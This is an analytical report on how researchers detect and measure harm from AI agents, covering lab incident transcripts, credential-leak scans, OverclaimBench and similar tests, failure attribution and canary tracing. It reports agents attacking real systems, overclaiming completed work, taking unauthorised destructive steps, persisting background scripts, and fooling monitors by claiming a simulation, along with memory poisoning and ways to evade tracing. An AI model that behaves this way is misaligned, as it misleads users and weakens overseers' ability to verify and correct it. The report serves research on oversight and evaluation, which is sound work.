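Detection seems to have become faster. The most recent incident on OpenAI's page happened on 6 October and was public within ten days. By then OpenAI had extended its monitoring to all its evaluation and reinforcement learning runs. But a list compiled in mid-October can include an October incident only if somebody found it quickly, a problem known as right truncation. The same problem makes the concentration of cases in May and June hard to interpret. OpenAI's agents may have behaved better from July onwards, or the company may not yet have found the later cases. It has also blocked models from accessing the live internet during training and evaluation, which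 should have reduced the number of new cases.

### What transcripts can't show

Every delay in the table is longer than 30 days, Anthropic's default storage period for customers' inputs and outputs in 2025. If these had been unflagged customer runs under the same default, the transcripts would have been deleted before anyone looked.

Stored transcripts can also mislead the model that reviews them. Anthropic tested whether newer monitors, which read an agent's reasoning after a run, would have caught its first three incidents. They caught two but missed the malicious package, because Claude Mythos 5 had written repeatedly that it was in a simulation and the monitors accepted this. In one comparison, a monitor flagged 1% of actions with access to the agent's reasoning and about 50% without it, according to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*.

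An agent's reasoning sometimes reveals that it is doing something wrong, so removing the reasoning from every review would discard useful evidence. The agent that downloaded the hospital data wrote several times that its actions might not be ethical, but continued. A company could have one model review only the actions and another review the full transcript, and send a case to staff if either flagged it.

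A grading model had already looked at that agent's answers during the run, but it did not consistently treat the behaviour as a problem. Grading models can misbehave too. According to Forlini, one tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings from an evaluation in the 6 October incident.

A stored transcript may be false. METR found that 7% of the transcripts it examined from the Hugging Face intrusion were spoofed, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Investigators can catch some fakes by comparing transcripts with records the agent could not access, such as the affected organisation's own logs.

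Even a genuine transcript ends when the run does, so it can't show what happened afterwards. If an agent copied a database, the transcript can show the copying but not whether the victim later spent a month replacing passwords. Nor can it show who opened the link to an image the agent posted.

Reviewers can also overlook harm that a transcript does show. In July, Anthropic reported that the model in the Opus 4.7 case took credentials and gained access to data. In a later report, Anthropic added that the model had also deleted records.

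Motives are even harder to establish. Anthropic first concluded that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had apparently believed their targets were simulated. After more analysis, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed.

The company changed its mind partly because of resampling, restarting the model from a point in the transcript, sometimes with the evidence edited, to see what it does. Making it clearer that the environment was real barely changed Mythos 5's actions, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model that had stopped its attack in the original run continued it in most of the reruns, so stopping may have been luck. A search of transcripts measures the harm that happened, which can differ a lot from the harm the same model would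 usually do in that situation.

### Why the rates don't apply to customers

Anthropic's figures give very different rates of harm, mainly because the sets of runs differ in how many gave a model both a reason and an opportunity to attack something real. Six harmful runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, and seven out of 481 million is about one in 69 million. In a recreation of a misconfigured exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

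Customers' runs differ from all of these. In the incidents, Anthropic had told the models to carry out a cyberattack and had left off the safeguards that come with its released products. Anthropic considers the same behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and found that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked the first three incidents. Two of the four incidents also involved versions other than the finished, released model. Training differs from a customer's single request because a model may attempt similar tasks many times and be rewarded for finishing them.

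These differences suggest that customers' agents break into strangers' systems less often than the test agents did, but not that they do less harm of other kinds. A customer's agent often has permission to use real files and a payment account. When the office manager's agent deleted "2023-old", it used valid access rights to do something that looked like what she had asked for, so it would not have triggered safeguards against hacking.

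The search method doesn't transfer well to customers' use of agents either. In a test that should be sealed, any contact with the internet is a warning sign. Many customers want their agents to contact outside systems, so the same check would flag a large share of normal work. The reviewing model would then have to judge whether each action was what the customer wanted, often without information about which files mattered or whether a backup existed.

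OpenAI has tried a different signal in customers' conversations, which is whether the user's mood got worse. It found that conversations where this happened were about twice as likely to contain violations of its Model Spec, the rules it publishes for how its models should behave. AI judges reviewing the conversations also identified some problems that users did not seem to have noticed. Tracking mood is useful for finding faults that annoy people during a conversation, but it can miss harm from an agent, which often surfaces later, because the user may be satisfied at the time, as the office manager probably was on reading "Done, 40 GB freed".

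Monitoring customers' agents while they work has similar limits. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the company's monitor can stop a conversation when it detects a possible problem, such as a destructive change. OpenAI warns that the monitor can both miss problems and flag legitimate activity, and that a flag means only that somebody should review what the agent did.

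## Scans of public code: leaked credentials and late-found flaws

Outsiders can't search an AI company's transcripts, but anyone can download public code and its history. Developers keep code in repositories, which store every saved change, or commit, with its date, author and a short message. A researcher who finds a mistake today can work out when it entered the code, even if nobody noticed it then. Repositories also contain the commits that caused no trouble, so researchers can calculate what share of commits did, which they can't do from collections of published incidents. But to study agents, they need to know which commits an agent wrote, and the history often doesn't record that.

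### How scanners find leaked credentials

A credential is a password, key or token that gives a person or program access to a service. It leaks when a person or an agent publishes it, usually in code or a settings file. Deleting it in a later commit doesn't undo the leak, because the earlier version of the file stays in the repository's history.

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) describes how the company scans new public commits on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site. Many services issue keys with a recognisable prefix or structure that a scanner can search for. Passwords have no standard format, so GitGuardian looks for random-looking strings and uses machine learning to judge from the surrounding code whether they are real credentials. For some services, it can also test a key by checking whether the service accepts a request made with it.

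A leaked key works until its owner cancels it, which can take years. GitGuardian retested credentials it had confirmed as working in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and just over 64% in January 2026, so fewer than one in ten of the keys that worked at the start of 2025 stopped working that year. The sample leaves out keys that no longer worked when GitGuardian first checked them, so the share of all leaked keys that still work is probably lower.

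GitGuardian thinks many owners leave a leaked key in place because replacing it could break the systems that depend on it. Warnings often don't help. In a joint study with Google, GitGuardian sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 organisations about leaked private keys, and the response rate was below 10%.

A scan shows that a key is exposed, but not whether anyone has misused it. If a stranger uses a leaked key to rent servers, the charge appears on the owner's cloud bill, which doesn't show which commit exposed the key.

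### Leaks in agent-assisted commits

GitGuardian found 28.65 million new credentials in public commits in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. The number of commits grew faster, by 43% to 1.94 billion, so leaks per commit fell by about 6%. GitHub's filter, which blocks some common kinds of key before publication, probably helped lower the rate.

GitGuardian studied agents by looking at commits that listed Claude Code as a co-author. Of these, 3.2% leaked a credential, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. They made up 0.4% of commits and 0.9% of leaked credentials, or roughly 260,000.

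The Claude Code rate peaked in August at 31 leaks per 1,000 commits, about 2.4 times the human rate, and fell to 13 by December, about the same as the human rate. GitGuardian notes that the decline coincided with the release of a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in late September.

The yearly and monthly figures are also inconsistent, because the yearly leak rate is 3.2% but no monthly rate was above 3.1%. December accounted for about 28% of the year's Claude Code commits and had a leak rate of 1.3%, so the monthly figures imply a yearly rate of about 2.6% at most. GitGuardian excludes repositories with extreme leak rates, and may have done so for only one set of figures.

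Commit size could explain much of the gap. From April, Claude Code commits averaged about twice as many lines as other commits, so twice as many leaks per commit would mean about the same number per line. GitGuardian gives conflicting accounts of whether Claude Code commits were still larger at the end of the year, so it is hard to tell whether smaller commits explain the later fall.

People who use agents may also differ from other developers. Beginners may be more likely both to use an agent and to publish a key by mistake. Agent users may build more projects on new AI services, whose keys GitHub's filter is slower to detect. A fairer comparison would follow the same developers on similar projects, with and without an agent.

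GitGuardian sells scanning software, so it benefits when readers find leaks alarming. But it warns against blaming the gap on the tool alone, since developers decide what to accept and publish.

Scans of public code also miss private code, where credentials are more common. GitGuardian found at least one credential in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored and 5.6% of the public ones. Strangers can't read a private repository unless somebody breaks in or makes it public, so harm from the credentials in it can take even longer to appear.

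### Vulnerabilities traced back to AI-written commits

A scanner can spot many leaked keys as soon as somebody publishes them. A vulnerability, which is a flaw that an attacker could exploit, is usually harder to find and may sit in the code for years. Vibe Security Radar, a project at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech), starts from vulnerabilities that are already public and works backwards:

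1. It collects security advisories, the notices that describe known vulnerabilities, from public databases.
2. It looks for the commit that fixed each one.
3. It uses git blame, a tool that shows which commit last changed each line of code, to find where the faulty lines came from.
4. It checks those earlier commits for the signatures of 40 AI coding tools.
5. A language model studies the fix to understand the vulnerability, then judges whether each AI-marked commit caused it.

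The final step is needed because the last commit to change a line may only have reformatted it. The project acknowledges that the model can still make mistakes.

Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*, published in April 2026, reports 74 confirmed cases, 14 of them critical and 25 high-risk. About 18 dated from 2025. The monthly count rose from six in January 2026 to 15 in February and 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*.

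Part of the rise probably reflects how much more code agents were writing. Hanqing Zhao, who founded Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, told Infosecurity Magazine that Claude Code alone had accounted for over 4% of public GitHub commits in the previous month. About 20 of the confirmed cases also come from a single project, OpenClaw, an AI assistant that became the fastest-growing project in GitHub's history in January 2026. On 24 March, OpenClaw accounted for five of the ten most recent entries on the *Vibe Security Radar* dashboard. When many people examine one popular project, the count can rise even if agents' code is no worse than before.

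Zhao estimates that the true number of cases is five to ten times higher, or roughly 400 to 700. He points to OpenClaw, which has more than 300 advisories and relies heavily on AI-written code. The team can confirm only about 20 cases there because the developers have removed most traces of AI use. If AI tools had caused all 300, the radar would have found about one in 15. But people may have written some of those flaws, and OpenClaw may be unusual. The estimate is an informed guess that isn't calculated from a representative sample.

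The undercount has causes besides missing signatures. The dashboard listed 46,831 advisories but had a fix for only 24% of them, so the radar could not trace the other 35,600 or so. It also misses flaws that nobody has found or published yet, which are likely to be especially common in recent code.

The radar doesn't show whether agents write less secure code than people do. That would require tracing human-written vulnerabilities in the same way and comparing both counts with the amount and age of each kind of code. The radar also counts vulnerabilities whether or not anyone has exploited them.

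### How long defects survive

Most defects never get a security advisory. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) looked for defects directly in 302,579 AI-marked commits from 6,299 GitHub repositories. The commits came from GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin, and each repository had at least 100 stars, which users give to projects they like.

The researchers ran static analysis, which checks code for known problems without executing it, on the files before and after each commit. They counted a commit as the source of a problem if the problem appeared only afterwards, on a line the commit had changed. They then checked whether the problem was still in the latest version of the repository.

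The commits introduced 484,366 issues. Of these, 89.3% were code smells, such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but may never cause a failure. Another 6.0% were correctness issues and 4.7% were security issues. The issues were concentrated in about 9% of the commits.

AI-marked commits fixed slightly more code smells than they introduced (439,817 versus 432,748), but they introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed.

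Liu and colleagues could follow 464,900 of the issues, and 22.7% were still there at the end:

| Time since the commit | Issues tracked | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3–6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6–9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

The share barely depends on age. Developers may fix most issues within weeks and leave the rest indefinitely, though the age groups also contain different projects and tools. In one case, Devin added a reference to a variable that did not exist, which would crash the program whenever that code ran. The maintainer took 42 days to fix it. In another, Claude Code wrote file-loading code that ignored every error. Somebody fixed that within hours, but an error handler like this can hide a failure for a long time, because the program carries on as if the file had loaded.

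The survival rate is less certain than the sample size suggests. Two of the researchers checked 99 issues by hand. Their published accuracy figures imply that the software labelled about 12% of the issues that were gone as still present, and about 19% of those still present as gone. Correcting for both errors would lower the overall survival rate from 22.7% to about 16%, but 99 cases are too few for a precise correction.

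Other errors make the rate too low. The software counted an issue as resolved if somebody deleted or rewrote the whole file, even if they never noticed the problem. The study also included commits from every branch of a repository, so issues in drafts that developers later abandoned could count as resolved too.

Liu and colleagues did not compare these results with human-written code because they could not be sure that unmarked commits contained no AI-written code. Without that comparison, their data can't be used to determine whether defects from AI tools last unusually long.

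*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) compares agents' commits with other commits, and its results mostly favour agents. When a person fixed a bug, Khosravani and Mockus checked whether an agent had written the previous commit to the same file. If agents' commits caused bugs as often as other commits did, an agent's share of these previous commits should match its share of all commits in the project. The actual share was a third of the expected share for Claude Code, 0.38 times for OpenHands and 0.56 times for Aider. Developers also reversed 1.1% of Claude Code's commits, compared with 1.6% of human ones, but they reversed OpenHands' commits more often than human ones.

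This is evidence against the idea that agents' code is generally worse, but the bug measure counts only fixes that people made, so it leaves out mistakes that agents repaired themselves. There may be many of these, since 55% of Claude Code's commits in the projects studied had messages that mentioned fixing bugs. Agents' code is also newer on average, so people have had less time to find its bugs.

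### How researchers tell who wrote a commit

All these studies depend on traces that agents leave. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes how an agent may appear as a commit's main author, list itself as co-author in a trailer (a labelled line at the end of the commit message) or add a line such as "Generated by: Claude". Researchers match these traces against lists of known agents.

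| Trace | Example | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Co-author trailer | A line naming Claude as co-author | Users can turn it off or delete it |
| Bot account | Devin's own GitHub account | Many agents use the developer's account instead |
| Tag in the author's name | "(aider)" after a developer's name | Few tools add one |
| Phrase in the message | "Generated by Replit" | A developer can edit the message |
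| Settings file | A file called CLAUDE.md | It suggests that the project uses an agent, but not for which commits |

When a commit carries a trace of AI use, the trace is usually reliable. Liu and colleagues checked 99 marked commits and found that all were labelled correctly. But a commit usually looks entirely human-written if the developer pasted in code from a chatbot, accepted an inline suggestion from Copilot or let an agent commit under the developer's own name.

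Traces can also disappear later, when a maintainer accepts a pull request (a proposal to merge a set of changes into a project). *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) notes that the maintainer can squash the pull request's commits into one, and the co-author trailers may not survive.

The number of agent commits found depends heavily on the search method. Khosravani and Mockus found 850,157 Claude Code commits in a collection of public code from October 2025. Searching only for Claude Code's bot account would have found 28,154 (3.3%). Commits by OpenAI's Codex are even harder to find. Another dataset contains 814,522 pull requests from Codex, but Khosravani and Mockus found only 843 commits marked as Codex's. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) reports that Codex commits appear under the developer's login and that fewer than 2% carry any marker.

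Researchers rarely know how many agent commits they have missed, but one project allows a direct check. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a computer-checkable mathematical proof written by language models. The models made all 2,778 commits, but only 788 (28.4%) have an agent's name or trailer. Early on, agents running on people's computers had used those people's Git accounts. A standard search would have labelled nearly three-quarters of the project's commits as human, though one research project can't show what is typical.

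Georgia Tech hopes to close this gap by recognising AI-written code from its style. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, cast doubt on how well this will work. They removed the signatures from agents' commits and trained detectors to tell these commits apart from human ones, using a dataset of 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories. Agents had signed 5.9% of the commits in the main test. The best detector found about half of these, but only a third of the commits it flagged came from a known agent.

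Most of the clues that an agent had written a commit were in the commit message. A typical Claude Code message had 73 words, compared with 10 for a human one. Among commits of similar size from the same project and month, a detector that used only the code did barely better than chance at identifying Claude Code's work. A developer who replaces the agent's message with a short one would therefore remove most of the evidence of the agent's involvement.

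The detectors may be somewhat better than these figures suggest. The dataset labels a commit "human" if nobody found an agent's mark on it, so some of the apparent false alarms could be unmarked agent commits. Because of this uncertainty, researchers can't use the detectors to correct the labels. Horikawa and colleagues recommend that coding agents record their authorship when they make a commit, since nobody can reliably recover it afterwards.

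### How missing labels narrow the gap

In this invented example, a repository host has 1 million commits, of which agents wrote 200,000. Agents leak a credential in 3% of their commits and people in 1% of theirs. Half of the agents' commits are marked as written by an agent.

The 100,000 marked commits contain 3,000 leaks, which gives the correct rate of 3%. The other 900,000 commits all look human, but they contain 8,000 leaks by people and 3,000 by unmarked agents, a combined rate of 1.22%. Agents therefore appear to leak about 2.5 times as often as people, when the true figure is three times.

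The error grows as agents write more of the code, even if nothing else changes:

| Share of commits that agents wrote | Rate in marked commits | Rate in commits that look human | Measured ratio | True ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 1.05% | 2.9 | 3 |
| 20% | 3% | 1.22% | 2.5 | 3 |
| 60% | 3% | 1.86% | 1.6 | 3 |

A researcher who repeated the study each year could conclude that agents were catching up with people, when in fact agents had taken over more of the work. Missing labels raise the apparent human rate but don't change the rate in marked commits, so they can't explain GitGuardian's 2025 results, where the rate in marked commits fell from 31 to 13 per 1,000.

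The example assumes that marked and unmarked agent commits are equally risky. Suppose instead that careless developers are more likely to remove the marks, so that agents leak in 2% of marked commits and 4% of unmarked ones. The average for agents is still 3%, but the measured ratio falls to 1.5. If agents leak in 5% of marked commits and 1% of unmarked ones, the measured ratio rises to 5 and exaggerates the gap.

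If researchers knew what share of agent commits lacked marks, they could correct the first table but not the last two cases. For those, they would also need the leak rate in unmarked agent commits, which they could measure in projects with both human and agent commits where somebody has recorded who made each one.

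## Controlled tests: agents' reports and tracing methods

Scans of public code can't show that an agent caused a problem if nobody recorded its involvement. In a controlled test, the experimenters set the task, record every action and can inspect the system afterwards, so they can check whether an agent's closing message is true, whether an investigator can find the step that caused a failure, and whether an outsider can trace an agent to its operator. The weakness is that test tasks differ from ordinary ones, often because researchers designed them to provoke failures.

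### Agents' reports in a live laboratory

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes six agents that ran for two weeks on OpenClaw, with Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5 as the model. The agents had email accounts, a shared chat server and unrestricted shell access. Twenty AI researchers talked to them and tried to make them fail.

One researcher gave an agent called Ash a made-up password by email, then asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so with the researcher's approval it wiped its own mail set-up and reported that the secret was gone. Ash's owner, who had not agreed to this, could still read the email on the mail provider's website and had to reinstall the agent's mail software. If the password had been real, anyone who trusted the report would have had no reason to change that password.

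A report can also be accurate but leave out something important. When a researcher asked Ash to monitor a file, it started two background scripts with no instruction to stop and announced "Setup Complete!" It didn't mention that the scripts would keep using the owner's server until somebody found them.

Shapira and colleagues looked for weaknesses and did not estimate how often they occur. They also describe five cases in which the agents mostly resisted, for example by refusing to forge an email's sender. Their examples of false reports and the Replit agent's false statement that a rollback would not work show that false reports happen, but estimating a rate requires many runs of the same tasks.

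### How often agents misreport their work

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) ran such a test, called OverclaimBench, in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. In each of its five tasks, an agent had to review a set of files, for example to check a payments service before its release. The files were short enough for every model to process at once. The experimenters planted one to four defects in each set and asked the agent, in the prompt, to say what its review had covered.

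The test covered 12 models in 1,140 runs. An agent counted as having opened a file if it saw a single line that appeared in no other file. A Claude model then compared each agent's report with the list of files that agent had opened.

| What the agent did | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and said so | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Skipped files and did not mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
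| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Agents skipped at least one file in 774 runs, and in 80.4% of those they gave a misleading report, either by claiming a complete review or by not mentioning the gap. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, but their users knew that some of the work still needed checking. Agents that opened every file still missed about a third of the defects, so even a truthful report of a complete review did not mean that all the defects had been found. In 17.8% of these runs, the agents covered less than half of the lines.

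The models misled in different ways. Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 36 of its 61 incomplete runs and never omitted the gap without making that claim. Grok-4.6 made a false claim in 8 of its 82 incomplete runs and failed to mention the gap in another 54. A company that checked reports for false statements would catch Opus 5's misleading reports but miss most of Grok's.

In a separate experiment with six models, Smyth and colleagues required the main agent to delegate parts of the work to other agents, called subagents. More of the reviews then covered every file, but 83% to 100% of the incomplete ones were still misleading, depending on the model. The main agent may sometimes just repeat what its subagents report. Anthropic has acknowledged that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without checking them.

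The rates are probably higher than in everyday use. The tasks were deliberately large and complicated, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false reports. The experimenters also refined them using Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. But the agents could have completed the tasks, and the prompts didn't encourage them to hide gaps in their work. Smyth and colleagues also cite a study of 20,574 real coding sessions, in which inaccurate self-reports made up about 23% of the known episodes of misaligned behaviour. That figure doesn't show how many sessions contained a false report.

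Developers have tried to train this behaviour away, with mixed results. OpenAI gave an earlier model, o3, impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. OpenAI said this reduced false claims. The three GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench came out after that work, and 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were misleading.

In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers these omissions under "Blocker Deception". OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce them. Customers who run the same models in their own software would not automatically get those instructions, so the rate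 of misleading reports may depend on the product as well as the model.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor. Smyth and colleagues tried to prevent such recognition by writing prompts that didn't sound like a test. If models misreport more when they think nobody is checking, the true rates on tasks like these would be higher than the measured rates.

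### Claims that don't match the system

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' closing messages with the final state of the database in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. The agents failed in 1,730 of them. In 616 of those failures (36%, or about 6% of all conversations), the agent told the customer that it had done the job.

False claims made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecoms support, where the simulated customer could verify the result independently. Advani is cautious about attributing the difference to independent checking, because only one of the three settings allowed it. If that is the cause, false claims are probably more common when agents cause harm off-platform, because the person reading the agent's message often can't see the system it acted on.

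Advani also tested whether language models could spot the false claims by reading transcripts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none of the five models scored above 0.65 with any of the several sets of instructions tried. The models tended to accept confident closing messages as true. A much simpler program, trained to recognise word patterns in transcripts with known outcomes, scored 0.83 on tasks that were not in its training data. The models tested included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The newer models that companies used for their transcript searches in the second half of 2026 may well do better, but they still can't check a database entry that the transcript doesn't show.

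Sometimes the evidence is available and the agent doesn't use it. In *RUIBench* (2026), a test in which coding agents control robots, 82.1% of Claude Code's failed attempts and 70.9% of Codex's ended with a claim of success. When the experimenters gave a fresh model only the last camera images the agent had received, the model recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. The agents had made most of these claims without looking again. This part of the test covered only 30 robot tasks, so the percentages are weak evidence about office work. But looking again before reporting success would be a remedy there too, at least when the result is visible.

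Automatic grading can exaggerate how often agents make false claims. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) re-examined recorded failures in tests of agents that use websites and desktop software. Graders had wrongly rejected acceptable work in 21.7% of the failures checked in one test, WebArena, and 14.0% in another, OSWorld. Suppose a test records 100 failures and the agent claims success in 45 of them, but 20 of the 100 were really successes. If the agent correctly reported all 20, it made 25 false claims in 80 real failures, which is 31% instead of 45%. (These numbers are invented.)

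The system can also give the agent false information. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) examines MedAgentBench, a test with simulated patient records. When an agent submits a change to a record, the test software checks the format and returns a success message, but never makes the change. The developers chose this simplification and documented it. An agent that then reports "I have updated the record" is repeating the false information it received.

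Advani's comparison with the database would count that agent's claim as false, but Smyth and colleagues' definition would not, because it compares the report with the agent's own evidence. Advani's measure is better for estimating how often users are misinformed, while Smyth and colleagues' is better for deciding whether to fix the agent or the service it used. Neither would have flagged the office manager's "Done, 40 GB freed" message, because it was true.

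### Finding the step that caused a failure

Someone who has noticed a loss and found the transcript still has to work out what went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark that tests whether language models can do this using logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. Each log is labelled with the agent most responsible and the exact step where the error occurred. The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step.

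Tracing a failure is difficult partly because it can have more than one reasonable explanation. Suppose the office manager's request had gone to three agents. The first lists the folders but leaves out when anyone last opened them, the second marks "2023-old" as unneeded, and the third deletes it without asking. One expert might blame the second agent for guessing, while another might blame the third for not asking.

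*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) criticises earlier benchmarks for treating failure attribution as a rigid labelling task. Its own benchmark allows several expert views of the same failure and includes the experts' reasons, so that researchers can also assess a method's reasoning. Allowing several views is closer to how a real investigation works, since a team may need to fix two or three steps to prevent a repeat.

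Ambiguity is unlikely to explain most of the low score on Who&When, though. If half of the logs had two equally good answers and the label recorded only one, an analyst who always chose a good answer would still match the label about 75% of the time, far above 14.2%.

Researchers have since proposed many other methods, and *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, lists several. Some turn the log into a graph of causes and effects. Another adapts spectrum analysis, a debugging technique for finding steps that are more common in failed runs than in successful ones. It works best with many comparable runs, but a firm investigating a lost folder may have only one. The Aegis project generates errors automatically, which makes it easier to know the right answer, but planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones.

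All these tests start with a run already known to have failed, so they measure how well an investigation might go, not whether anyone would start one.

The cause may also lie outside the transcript. Many agents keep notes from earlier tasks, and several agents may share them. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* that information that was harmless in one context can cause trouble when an agent reuses it in another. For example, an agent might correctly note that one project's "old" folders are safe to delete. Months later, another agent could apply that note to a shared drive and delete a client's contracts.

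An attacker can plant a harmful note in an agent's memory, which is known as memory poisoning. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher who didn't own the agent Ash got a link to an outside document, a "constitution" for the chat server, into its memory. The researcher could edit the document at any time, and added a list of supposedly banned members. When asked to enforce the bans, Ash removed people from the server. It also sent the link to another agent without being asked.

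The experimenters knew the cause because they had planted it. Someone who read only the final conversation could easily have blamed the model's judgement and switched models. The new model would have used the same memory and might have repeated the mistake. Chen and colleagues surveyed 683 papers and found little research on whether a repair also removes everything later derived from a bad memory entry. Many tests check only whether a system blocks the harmful action at the time.

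An investigator needs a record of what was in the agent's memory during the run and where each entry came from. If the memory links to an outside document, the investigator also needs the version the agent read, because the document may have changed since.

### Tracing an agent to its operator

An outsider harmed by an agent usually has no transcript and first has to find out whose agent was responsible. Chocron and colleagues tested a way to connect the affected service's records with the model vendor's. It uses a canary, a distinctive piece of text that the agent will read and pass on to its model.

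In the case of the price-monitoring agent that floods another company's API, it would work like this:

1. The company reports the problem to an organisation that vendors have authorised to make tracing requests, such as a police unit or a platform's abuse team.
2. That organisation arranges for the API to include an invented product code in its replies to the agent, and notes the time.
3. The agent sends the reply to its model, so the code enters the vendor's logs.
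4. The organisation sends the code and a narrow time window to each participating vendor.
5. The vendor with a match identifies the session and account, and can warn the operator or suspend the agent.

The time window keeps the search small, because the vendor only has to check sessions active then. The vendor runs the search internally, so the organisation making the request doesn't see other customers' data.

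When operators did not interfere, the search found every reference code that the researchers had put into simulated conversations and every random identifier in the replies from their test websites. A long random code is also very unlikely to appear in an unrelated session by chance.

The harder part is getting the code to the model intact. Agents often strip or summarise a web page before the model sees it. When a language model did the summarising, every visible code in the paper's published comparison survived more than 60% of the time. However, that comparison shows only the top eight of 30. Codes in filenames and visible text survived better than those in hidden fields. On a phone call, speech recognition could transcribe a code incorrectly and prevent a match.

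An operator who wants to avoid being traced can alter incoming text to remove canaries. Chocron and colleagues developed canaries based on meaning, which are harder to remove but are less reliable and produce more false matches.

The method depends on several assumptions:

- A vendor hosts the model, keeps logs of what it reads and links each session to an account.
- The investigator can put text where the agent will read it, and knows roughly when that happens.
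- The vendor cooperates honestly and accepts requests only from authorised organisations.

The method doesn't require the operator to cooperate or register the agent in advance. But it doesn't cover agents whose operators run the model on their own computers, because no vendor then has a log to search. It covers downloadable models only when an operator uses them through a hosting company. The search would also fail if the vendor had agreed to store nothing, unless the vendor made an exception for a short period.

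A search that finds nothing is hard to interpret, because the agent may never have read the code or may have changed it before passing it on. The agent may also use a vendor that doesn't take part, or no vendor at all.

A match shows that a session read the code, but not that the same session did the harm. If the code is on a public web page, agents that did no harm may read it too. The evidence is much stronger if the service sends the code only to the client that is causing the trouble.

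Chocron and colleagues got these near-perfect results with synthetic conversations, saved web pages and 15 hacking exercises on their own servers, rather than in ordinary use. They tested whether a search can find the text, but not whether a commercial vendor would accept a request, how quickly it would answer or how often it would identify the wrong customer.

The basic method also works only if the agent is still active or likely to return. It can't help if the agent finished its work before anyone noticed the harm, as with the leaked cloud key that a stranger exploits after 11 weeks.

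A possible exception is the unique text that many services already produce, such as order numbers. Chocron and colleagues note that any long enough text can serve as a canary if it is unique within the search window. When the agent bought the wrong printer cartridges, the shop probably showed it an order number, which the agent may have passed to its model. If the vendor still had the log a week later, that number could identify the session without anyone having planted a code, though somebody would first have to suspect that an agent had placed the order.

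## Surveys, complaints and payment disputes

Controlled tests use tasks that researchers chose, so several organisations have surveyed companies that run agents to learn whether anything has gone wrong in ordinary use. In surveys from 2025 and 2026, between 47% and 80% of respondents said something had, depending on the question. Most of the sponsors sell products for controlling agents, so they benefit from alarming results. The true figures could still be higher, because companies can report only the harm they know about.

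### What companies report

The 80% comes from *AI agents* (2025) by SailPoint, which sells software that controls access to company systems. SailPoint's contractor, Dimensional Research, surveyed 353 people with security responsibilities at companies with at least 1,000 employees. The firm gave them a list of actions and asked which ones their agents had performed beyond their intended scope. For example, 39% chose access to unintended systems, 23% chose revealing credentials and 16% chose ordering something. SailPoint subtracted the 20% who answered "never" and concluded that agents had taken unintended actions at the other 80% of companies.

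The published answers to this question don't include "I don't know", although several other questions had that option. They do include using the internet, which many agents are supposed to do. One summary in the report describes all 80% as cases of agents accessing and sharing inappropriate data, but only 33% of respondents chose accessing such data and 31% chose sharing it.

The research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) used more careful categories in a survey for Cequence Security, which sells protection for APIs and agents. According to TechInformed, 29% of the 202 respondents reported out-of-scope agent actions with a measurable impact, and 36% reported a near miss. Just over a third knew of no such action, and 1% were unsure. But EMA did not break down the impacts by type or severity, so the 29% could include anything from a brief data exposure to a ruinous loss.

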